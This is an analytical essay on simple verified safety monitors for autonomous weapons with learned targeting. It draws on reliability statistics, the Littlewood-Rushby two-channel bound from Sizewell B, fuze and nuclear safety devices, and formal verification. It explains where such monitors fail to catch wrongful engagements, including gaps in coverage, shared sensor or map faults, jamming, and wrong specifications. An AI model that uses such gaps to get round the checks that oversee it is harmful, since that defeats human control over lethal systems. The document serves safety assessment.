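# Simple Verified Safety Monitors in Autonomous Weapons and the Lethal Failures They Cannot Catch

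## Safety monitors, learned targeting and the limits of testing

A safety monitor is a simple, separate component that checks what a more complex component is about to do and can block or replace its action. Engineers already use such monitors in aircraft, and similar simple backups in nuclear reactors. An autonomous weapon, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, could use the same design. Many of these weapons rely on learned targeting, which is software trained on data to find, classify or choose targets. In practice, such software is too complex to prove correct, and testing cannot show that it almost never attacks the wrong person. With a monitor, engineers would try to thoroughly verify only the monitor itself and let it veto the targeting software's actions.

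Armed forces are expanding their use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). In a memo of 30 November, officials set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Current practice is some way behind these plans. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots.

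### One attack from sensing to release

In January 2026, a small drone at a test range in Sweden detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). People had defined the mission, set its limits and started it, and a pilot stood by with a live link but never had to step in. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, as Amir noted in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Weapons that find their own targets have existed since at least the 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy, which can detect and attack radar transmitters by itself, entered service.

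An attack of this kind, with a monitor added, runs through five steps:

1. Sense. A camera, radar or radio receiver delivers raw data, and a navigation unit estimates where the weapon is.
2. Classify. Software finds objects in the data, gives each a label such as "command vehicle" and works out its position on the ground. Learned software does most of its work here, because nobody can write down rules that tell a tank from a tractor in every light and from every angle.
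3. Select. Software ranks the labelled objects and picks one. The ranking may also come from training, or from a fixed table of priorities that officers wrote.
4. Check. The monitor compares the proposed attack with limits that people set beforehand, and allows or blocks it.
5. Release. The weapon drops its charge, fires, or dives at the target.

Scaleout, the company that supplied the Swedish drone's software, describes a comparable chain in its own account of a system that it tested at Karlskoga: perception, spatial reasoning, decision logic and control, all running on board. (The company names a different aircraft from the one in the press, so this may have been another flight.)

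The fourth step is generally called runtime assurance, which means keeping a system safe by monitoring it and intervening when necessary, instead of proving the whole system correct beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter. The filter receives the system's state, *x*, and the action the main controller has selected, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and outputs the action the system will take, *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the system within its safety limits and change the selected action no more than that requires. For a weapon, *u*<sub>des</sub> might be "release at this aim point", and *u*<sub>act</sub> would be either the same command or "hold". In one common form, the simplex architecture, the filter hands control to a trusted simple controller when the system is close to violating its safety limits.

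This arrangement is practical for learned software because the filter does not depend on how the main controller works inside. Engineers can retrain the targeting software every week without verifying the filter again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend runtime assurance to raise confidence in a system's safety, not to substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

A monitor could check whether a weapon stays within its engagement envelope, the limits on where, when and what it may attack. A simple monitor can check place and time using a map boundary and a clock. Target type is harder to check, because to confirm that an object is a command vehicle, the monitor would have to recognise command vehicles. That generally takes another learned classifier, which faces the same obstacles to proof as the one used for targeting.

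### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing, without using a monitor, that a weapon is safe enough. The relevant failure is a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the law or the weapon's orders do not allow it to attack. A demand is an occasion on which the weapon must act correctly to stay safe. The weapon's probability of failure on demand, *p*, is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand.

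The developer runs *n* trials and sees no failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the bound is

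*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where a trial may end without any cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30 but warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials (2,995 as calculated with the Python library reliability), and supporting a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take ten months and 3 million take more than 800 years. Even 1 in 1,000 is not an especially demanding standard for a weapon in mass use, because a force that launches 100,000 attacks at that failure rate should expect about 100 wrongful ones.

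The rule also covers only the best case, in which no trial fails. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, or about 1 in 630. A weapon with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a developer who hopes to pass needs a failure rate several times lower than the one claimed. The result applies only to the version tested. A retrained model is strictly a new product, and its trial count restarts at zero unless someone can argue that the old trials still apply.

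Public demonstrations fall far short of these numbers, though they are meant to show what a weapon can do, not how reliably it does it. In Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator used three armed drones to hit three separate targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which relays the maker's press release. Three successes in three independent trials would leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure.

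Aviation faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to run a single copy for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to need 114 years.

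Butler and Finelli also examined whether a record of steady repair could replace so much testing. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend to the required level and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

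Butler and Finelli accept one exception to this arithmetic: testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely, if engineers can run each test much faster than real time. The exception matters for weapons, which make comparatively few attacks, whereas a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. A simulator that completes an attack every tenth of a second would get through 3 million in three and a half days. For a developer with a good simulator, running enough trials is therefore easier than ensuring that they resemble the attacks the weapon will make in war.

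### Why trials that represent combat are hard to define

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, hold that random testing can give strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. This requires testers to draw each kind of case with exactly the probability it has in real operation, and to have a sound "oracle", a way of judging whether the system handled each case correctly.

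Engineers can estimate how often each kind of emergency will arise in a reactor, but in war the enemy can change how often a drone meets each kind of situation after testing has ended. Once enemy troops learn what the drone's software looks for, they can paint vehicles, build decoys, park next to a school or jam its navigation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told American forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that enemies will jam them "across the spectrum", as Harper reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (2026). Testers would have to assign probabilities to conditions like these before anyone has met them.

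Scaleout's Karlskoga trials took place at −18 °C, over snow, across a range of 5 km and against a short list of military vehicle types. Three thousand flights there without a failure would be good evidence of how the drone performs in snow against those vehicles, but very little evidence of how it would perform in a market town in August. The flights also wouldn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because a weakness that those few vehicles never expose would stay hidden however often the drone flew past them. Simulators have a similar limit, since their programmers decide what can appear in them.

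The test oracle, the means of judging whether each engagement was correct, is arguably the worse problem. Someone knows what every object on a test range is, but in combat, whether a man on a roof carried a rocket launcher or a length of pipe may stay in dispute for years, and investigators may never reach the site. If investigators record doubtful deaths as enemy fighters, the wrongful engagements among them go uncounted and the measured failure rate falls below the true one.

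Testing still finds faults and can support a modest claim within stated conditions, but it looks hopeless as support for a general claim of 1 wrongful engagement in a million attacks. Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing and pay for better test environments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and warns against gutting its existing testing capacity.

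### A modest claim for one part and perfection for the other

Littlewood and Rushby propose that assessors make different claims about the complex and simple components. Assessors accept that the complex component will sometimes fail, and claim only a reliability modest enough for testing to support. They claim that the simple component is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the critical way, however long it is used. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under certain conditions, assessors may then multiply the complex component's probability of failure by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

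The claim that a component is perfect can be easier to support than the claim that it fails once in a million times, even though it sounds more extreme. Perfection is a property that the component as a whole either has or lacks, and the evidence for it comes mainly from analysis and mathematical proof. Because a proof covers every input, nobody needs to know how often combat will produce each one, which largely removes the difficulty of sampling combat for this component. However, a single failure disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing for approval finds one, the developers must replace the entire component.

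A monitor might allow release only if the aim point lies inside a permitted area on a map. It is perfect if it would not give the wrong answer in any attack, however long it stays in service. Assessors cannot be certain of this, so they state a probability of imperfection, which is the chance that the monitor has at least one critical fault. They might put it at 1 in 100, mostly because they worry that the code mishandles areas that cross the 180° meridian. If that fault exists, the monitor is imperfect from its first day, even if it gives the right answer in thousands of attacks elsewhere.

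A monitor can err in two directions. In a missed intervention, it allows an action that it should have blocked, such as a drone releasing its weapon at an aim point 200 metres outside the permitted area. In a false intervention, it blocks or replaces an acceptable action. For example, it might refuse release against an enemy tank well inside the area, and the tank might then fire at the soldiers the drone was protecting. Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures and give each its own probability of imperfection. A monitor that always refused release would never miss an intervention, but it would make the weapon useless.

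Perfection also differs from correctness, which engineers judge against a written specification. Suppose the specification for the area monitor omits the case in which the drone loses its satellite signal. The programmers implement the specification faithfully, and a machine-checked proof confirms that they did. When jamming blocks the signal, the monitor keeps using the last position it received while the drone drifts across the boundary, so the monitor is not perfect even though its software is correct. Conversely, a monitor that writes the wrong date format into its log violates its specification but may still be perfect, because the error kills nobody. Hobbs and colleagues make a related distinction between verification ("Did we build the system right?") and validation ("Did we build the right system?").

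Even a truly perfect monitor guarantees only the monitored property, which is the condition it checks. Designers choose that property as a stand-in for the event they want to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby treat its fidelity, meaning how well it tracks that event, as a separate matter that varies from one demand to the next. Suppose that a farmer drives a tractor across a field inside the permitted area, and the learned software labels it an armoured vehicle and ranks it as the first target. The monitor correctly finds that the aim point is inside the boundary and allows the release. The weapon kills the farmer, even though the monitor has made no error in checking its property.

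The value of a perfect monitor therefore depends on its coverage, the share of the learned software's dangerous failures that violate the monitored property. A perfect area monitor bounds the risk of strikes outside the area if the map and position data it receives are correct. For the risk to the farmer, the only bound is still the one established by testing. An evaluation of any proposed monitor therefore has to identify which kinds of wrongful killing it limits and which it does not.

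## How a simple channel bounds the risk of a complex one at the Sizewell B reactor

The method of claiming perfection for one component and modest reliability for the other grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast of England. In the early 1990s, Littlewood helped assess its protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a fault occurs. The system has two components, called channels, and either can shut down, or "trip", the reactor on its own. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement.

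The primary channel is a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code. It decides when to trip the reactor, and it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare equipment so that it is rarely out of service. The secondary channel does much less and is hardwired, so it needs no software. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) adds that each channel contains four redundant sets of equipment and acts when two of the four vote for it. This redundancy protects against a broken part but not against a design error that all four sets share, which is the main worry with software.

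One channel was not enough to meet the reliability target. Many national regulators want evidence that a plant will release radioactive material less than about once in a million years, according to Welbourne in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur up to ten times a year, so protection against them must fail no more than about once in 10 million demands. Welbourne says nobody can justify claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands for a single system, because human errors in design, manufacture and operation can defeat all its redundant parts at once.

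The primary channel at Sizewell B had to meet a much lower standard, no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Demonstrating the integrity of its software still took about 250 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines. The Independent reported that a British Computer Society task force still called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in such a long program and suggested upgrading the hardwired system.

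Littlewood and Rushby write that nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary software was free of faults. The secondary channel was so simple that its engineers might have claimed it was fault-free, and a regulator might have accepted the claim with high confidence, though not with certainty. Assessors could then have put a number on that confidence and combined it with the 1 in 1,000 figure. The problem arose at Sizewell B, but Littlewood and Rushby worked out the full solution only later, so the assessors there did not use it.

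Even then, the argument would not have covered every fault. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989), so only the software-based primary system would protect against the rarest faults.

### Why two failure probabilities do not simply multiply

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. Welbourne describes multiplying the rates this way as normal practice for two systems that are different enough. In France, designers claimed a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 demands for one reactor protection system and 1 in 100 for a separate supporting system, and treated the two as independent. The Darlington plant in Canada has two computer-based shutdown systems, with independent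 claims of about 1 in 10,000 each.

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is correct only if channel B is equally likely to fail on a demand whether or not channel A fails on it. In experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, programmers separately wrote versions of the same program, and these versions tended to fail together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation is that some demands are intrinsically harder than others, so when A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and B is more likely to fail too.

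This can be written down exactly. For each demand, let θ<sub>A</sub> be the chance that a program developed in the way A was would fail on it, and let θ<sub>B</sub> be the same for B. Averaged over all demands, these give the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand, pfd<sub>A</sub> and pfd<sub>B</sub>. The probability that both channels fail is the average of the product θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>, which equals

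pfd<sub>A</sub> × pfd<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance term is positive when the same demands are hard for both channels. Suppose that neither channel ever fails on 99 demands in 100, and that on the remaining one each fails independently with probability 0.1. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, and the product of their failure probabilities is 1 in a million. But both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times that product, so almost all of the joint risk comes from the covariance term.

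In theory the covariance can be negative, if the developers' methods differ so much that demands that are hard for A are easy for B. Nobody knows how to show with confidence that this is true of a particular pair. Building one channel without software, as at Sizewell B, does not remove this uncertainty. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* analyses a software channel paired with a hardware one, and its bound still requires information about how difficulty varies for the hardware.

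Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a real licensing case in which engineers multiplied the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, to reach a required 1 in a million. The engineers argued that each channel's figure was pessimistic enough to offset any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism and dependence are very different things, and that trading one against the other requires knowing the size of both.

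They also calculated what evidence would support such a claim for two channels no worse than 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If an assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would, the whole system must handle 43,667 demands without failure before the assessor can claim 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure needs to see only 1,055. Some years earlier, an official British study group chaired by Littlewood had called extremely high reliability claims "not believable" when they rest on complete independence between software systems (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*).

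### The bound, line by line

Littlewood and Rushby get rid of the covariance by changing the question about B. They ask whether B is imperfect at all, and no longer whether it fails on this particular demand. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect, and suppose for now that both numbers are known. There are four possible cases, and the probability that the system fails is the sum over them:

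P(system fails) =

P(system fails | A fails, B imperfect) × P(A fails, B imperfect)

\+ P(system fails | A fails, B perfect) × P(A fails, B perfect)

\+ P(system fails | A works, B imperfect) × P(A works, B imperfect)

\+ P(system fails | A works, B perfect) × P(A works, B perfect)

The last two terms are zero because the system is safe whenever A works. The second is zero because a perfect B never fails, so only the first term remains.

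An imperfect B might still work on most of the demands that defeat A, but nobody knows how often. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This sets the first factor to 1 and turns the equation into an upper bound:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails, B imperfect)

By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect)

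Knowing that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The first factor is therefore just *p*<sub>A</sub>, and

P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

Newcomers tend to distrust the independence step. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains a closely related version of it with two urns. The first urn contains every demand the system could meet, and the black balls are the demands on which A fails. The second contains every version of B that similar engineers could have built by the same process, and the black balls are the imperfect versions. Building B means drawing once from the second urn. Meeting a demand means drawing from the first, and the colour of one ball cannot affect the colour of the other.

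Two ordinary channels have no such separation. A and B receive the same demand, so a single draw from the first urn affects both outcomes. Imperfection, however, is a global property of B, which either had a fault or had none before the demand arrived, whichever demand it was.

"Has a valid proof of correctness" is also a global property, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that it could not replace perfection in the derivation. B could have such a proof and still fail if its specification were wrong, so the second of the four terms would no longer be zero.

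With *p*<sub>A</sub> at 1 in 1,000 and *p*<sub>B</sub> at 1 in 100, the product gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. This bound averages over the uncertainty about whether B is perfect, and is easy to misread as the rate at which an actual system will fail. Engineers build B only once. There is a 99% chance that it is perfect, in which case the system never fails through a design fault, and a 1% chance that it is not, in which case the system may fail as often as A does.

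Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, also warn that a system's average probability of failure is not enough to work out its chance of surviving a lifetime of demands. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 1 in 100,000 demands, a system would have a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 demands without one. In the example above the chance is at least 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases the system could fail about 100 times.

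### Shared causes set a floor

The derivation took both probabilities as known. Littlewood and Rushby separate two kinds of uncertainty here. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, like the fall of a coin whose bias is known. Epistemic uncertainty is an assessor's doubt about the world, such as doubt about what the bias is, and more evidence can reduce it. Assessors do not know *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. They have beliefs about the two numbers, which together form a joint distribution *F*, and their own probability that the system fails is at most

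∫ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> d*F*(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>)

If an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers are independent, this is the product of the two averages, *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>. They usually aren't independent, because an assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt B as well.

Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be good, with *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.0002 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.002, or poor, with *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.0018 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and multiplying them gives 0.00001. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 0.0000164, which is 64% higher.

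Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such dependence is concern about something common to both channels, such as a sensor or a misread requirement. Hard demands should not create it, they think, because a machine-checked proof about B covers hard and easy demands alike. They therefore gather all the dependence into one number, *C*, the assessors' probability that a shared cause of failure exists. If it does, they assume that A is certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

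P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are now the assessors' average estimates on the supposition that there is no shared cause.

In their example, *C* is 0.00001, *P*<sub>A</sub> is 0.001 and *P*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, a value for which assessors would need separate evidence. The result is about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. They think *C* could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million for two channels that share almost nothing. They chose 1 in 100,000 because *C* also has to cover any other dependence in the assessors' beliefs, and because British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than that for common-cause faults.

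However good the two channels are, the bound cannot fall below *C*:

| *C* | *P*<sub>A</sub> | *P*<sub>B</sub> | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00101 |

The second row is a variant from *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that restates the method for engineers. Cutting B's probability of imperfection to a tenth reduces the total by slightly less than half. In the third row, the product of the channel figures is a thousand times smaller than in the first, but the bound has only halved. In the last row, a shared cause is as likely as a failure of A. A alone would then fail about twice in 1,000 demands, and adding a B that is 99% likely to be perfect lowers that rate by only about half.

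Littlewood and Rushby see two ways to interpret this result. One is to distrust any claim of extremely high reliability that depends on shared causes having a tiny probability. The other is to conclude that their method is too crude, because *C* combines shared faults with correlation in what assessors believe.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

In Littlewood and Povyakalo's 2013 analysis, assessors make a separate statement about each channel and need not say how the two are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise its most attractive result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that channel A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

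The system can be worse than the product of the two claims only if at least one claim is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts, here 5% plus 10%, or 15%, however the doubts are related.

Although this result has no separate *C*, the 15% of doubt still includes shared causes, and the result sets no limit on how bad the system is if that doubt is justified. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A is better than 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. This assessor can be at least 90% confident of a system figure below 1 in 10 million. Yet the best guaranteed bound on the assessor's average probability of system failure is about 1 in 20, because both 5% doubts could be justified together and the system could then fail every time.

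The figure falls quickly as the assessor adds further beliefs. If the same assessor is also certain that A's probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 and that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10, the formula gives about 5 in a million. (Littlewood and Povyakalo print 1 in 100,000, apparently because of an error in one term.) They also give a better justification for the engineers' habit of multiplying pessimistic figures, at least where B may be perfect. If assessors raise each average estimate by one standard deviation before multiplying, the product is a safe bound whatever the dependence between their beliefs.

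The model of Zhao and colleagues deals with a different weakness, which is that testing does little to support a claim of perfection. A long run without failures is what one would expect from a perfect channel, but also from one that fails once in a billion demands. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successes need not raise confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is no greater than some tiny number ε. For a reactor that expects two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence of no failure in its whole life. If *p*<sub>B</sub> now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

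P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

Setting ε to zero gives back the original result.

Quasi-perfection gives a tighter bound than strict perfection only after a great deal of testing. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with numbers loosely based on an old experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed. They set ε at 1 in a million and claim 1 in 10,000 for A. After 100,000 clean tests of B, the system bound is about 0.000075 with either model. After 10 million, it falls to about 0.000001 with quasi-perfection but stays at about 0.000075 with strict perfection. Each bound holds with 85% confidence.

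For a weapon, quasi-perfection brings back the need for tests that represent combat, because a probability of failure, however small, depends on which demands arise and how often.

All these refinements still depend on assessors being able to quantify their doubts honestly. A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked whether assessors facing legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few points of a distribution than the whole distribution. Zhao and colleagues agree that this is still difficult, and say that an assessor who cannot provide even a few points should decline to make the claim.

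### From a reactor to a weapon

The argument carries over to an autonomous weapon if withholding fire takes the place of shutting down the reactor. Channel A is the learned targeting software and channel B is the safety monitor. A demand is an occasion when an attack would be wrongful, so the weapon must hold its fire. The targeting software can withhold fire by not proposing the attack, and the monitor can do so by blocking it. A wrongful attack then requires both channels to fail, just as a missed shutdown at Sizewell B does.

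Like the secondary channel there, a monitor usually covers only some demands. Let *c* be its coverage of the targeting software's dangerous failures. Leaving shared causes aside, the bound on wrongful engagements becomes

*P*<sub>A</sub> × [*c* × *P*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *c*)]

With *P*<sub>A</sub> at 0.001, *P*<sub>B</sub> at 0.01 and a coverage of 90%, this is 0.000109, about 1 in 9,000. Proving the monitor perfect would improve it only to 1 in 10,000. Further verification would therefore achieve little, and the developer would do better to widen what the monitor checks or improve the targeting software.

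A force that installs one monitor design in all its drones is also relying on a single sample from the possible monitors. If that design has a fault, every drone has it, and the fault could allow many wrongful engagements before anyone traces the cause.

The mapping borrows several premises from the reactor, some of which fit a weapon badly:

- Withholding fire is safe, and the weapon can still do it when the monitor objects. The engineers' chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's method lists a guaranteed safe state as its first condition. An unnecessary reactor trip mostly costs money, but a false intervention in combat can cost soldiers their lives, and the bound above leaves that cost out. A missile already in its final dive may have nowhere harmless to go.
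- Either component can withhold fire by itself. If the monitor's veto reaches the trigger only through the main computer, a crash of that computer could disable both. Littlewood and Rushby require as little coordinating machinery as possible between the channels for this reason.
- The whole monitor is simple enough to be perfect, including the parts that load the map and read the clock. Sizewell's secondary channel used no software. Littlewood and colleagues warned in 1998 that engineers should expect design faults even in quite small and simple programs, which is awkward for a monitor written in code.
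- Shared causes are rare. The figure of 1 in 100,000 for *C* came from nuclear practice, and there is no reason to expect it of a small drone whose targeting software and monitor use the same satellite receiver and the same map. If either input puts the weapon on the wrong side of a boundary in 1 attack in 1,000, the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the first.
- *P*<sub>A</sub> has a stable value, and demands arrive independently. Zhao and colleagues defend this for reactors because months of normal running separate one demand from the next. Fifty drones sent to one village in the same minute meet almost the same demand fifty times, and an enemy who has studied the weapon can choose which demands it meets.

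## Evidence for perfection in fuzes, nuclear weapons and verified software

The accuracy of the two-channel bound depends on the assessors' estimate of the monitor's probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple component that engineers have analysed thoroughly. They concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they have little idea which values assessors would choose in practice. Their worked example uses 1 in 100, a deliberately pessimistic value.

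Their range is a judgement about how proofs go wrong, not a count of simple programs that later turned out to have faults. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) reviewed the ways a proof can mislead and suggested about 1 in 10,000, drawing on personal experience. Aviation offers some indirect support. Its guidelines for critical software, DO-178B, list 65 assurance objectives for the second-highest level and 66 for the highest, yet the failure rates associated with the two levels are roughly 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour. Rushby asks how one extra objective, a stricter measure of test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable. He thinks the best explanation is that all this checking raises the chance that the software has no critical faults. Littlewood and Rushby add that such software has a good record in service, but that record does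 not show how large the chance is.

An assessor has four main kinds of evidence: the simplicity of the design, machine-checked proof, tests without failure, and the record of similar products.

### Simple safety devices in fuzes and nuclear weapons

Weapons have long contained simple devices that can prevent a detonation. A fuze sets off a munition's main charge, and its safety mechanism should stop it from arming until the munition is well clear of the people who launched it. In an artillery shell, one lock may open only under the shock of firing and another only when the shell spins. The US military's fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, which must respond to different physical conditions. It also sets limits on failure:

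- Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence, the probability that the fuze arms or functions must not exceed 1 in a million.
- While a tube-launched munition is still in its tube, the limit for arming is 1 in 10,000.
- From then until the munition reaches a safe distance, the limit for arming is 1 in 1,000.

Nuclear weapons have stricter limits. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set criteria for premature nuclear detonation that American designers still use. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the probability must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident.

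Designers try to meet these criteria with "strong links", which are robust switches that keep electrical energy away from the detonators. A strong link closes only when it receives a long, specific pattern of signals that a short circuit or a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. For example, a pattern of 24 pulses, each of which can be one of two kinds, is one of about 16.8 million possibilities. Modern weapons typically have two strong links in series, one that responds to a deliberate human command and one that responds to the conditions of flight. They also have "weak links", which are parts that the weapon cannot detonate without and that fail in a fire before the strong links do.

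These probabilities come mostly from analysis and tests of individual parts, and none were established by counting accidents or running millions of trials. Engineers can work this way because the devices are physically simple. A sliding metal barrier between two explosives has only a few positions, and engineers can heat, drop and crush it until it breaks. Its behaviour also tends to change gradually, so a test at one temperature gives some evidence about nearby temperatures. Software lacks this continuity, so a program with one wrong character may give the right answer on every map except one.

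The fuze and nuclear figures also largely concern parts that break or meet extreme conditions, rather than the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby leave such hardware failures out of their model because engineers understand them better and expect them to matter less than design faults. The record of strong links therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability of imperfection for a monitor written in code, but it does support building the last step of a monitor in hardware. Some pacemakers already have a purely hardware "safety core" behind their more complex software. On a drone, a physical switch in the firing circuit could be designed to close only when it receives a coded signal from the monitor, so that a crashed computer or a shorted wire would be very unlikely to release the weapon.

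All these devices prevent accidents, but none of them evaluates the target. If a gun crew mistakes a hospital for a barracks and fires at it, a perfect fuze will arm in flight and detonate at the hospital.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

To verify a monitor formally, engineers write a mathematical statement of what it must do and a mathematical description of the program. A software tool then checks a proof that the program satisfies the statement. Littlewood and Rushby point to tools that instead generate the monitor automatically from the mathematical statement, with a guarantee that the monitor matches it.

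Rushby identifies three concerns that should determine how much an assessor trusts the result.

Rushby's greatest concern is that the formal statement may be wrong. If it contradicts itself, the tool can prove anything from it, but engineers have good methods for ruling this out. More often the statement is consistent but doesn't mean what its writers intended. For example, an engineer might define "inside the permitted area" in a way that includes a hole drawn to exclude a hospital. Rushby reports that researchers who ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications in the Z notation, some of them from industry, found flaws in most. The remedy is to try to prove things that should follow from the statement, such as "no point in the hospital grounds is permitted". Other people found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none that invalidated a theorem.

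Verification can also be incomplete. The proof may cover only an algorithm that a programmer then translates into C by hand, or it may assume exact arithmetic where the processor rounds. Rushby therefore recommends thoroughly testing the finished program even after a proof, using tests generated from the formal specification.

He worries least about the proof tools. All the major ones have had flaws, but he knew of no false result that had come into wider use. Some tools also confine the risk to a very small core, which in HOL Light is about 400 lines long. A stronger version of HOL Light has been used to prove that core sound.

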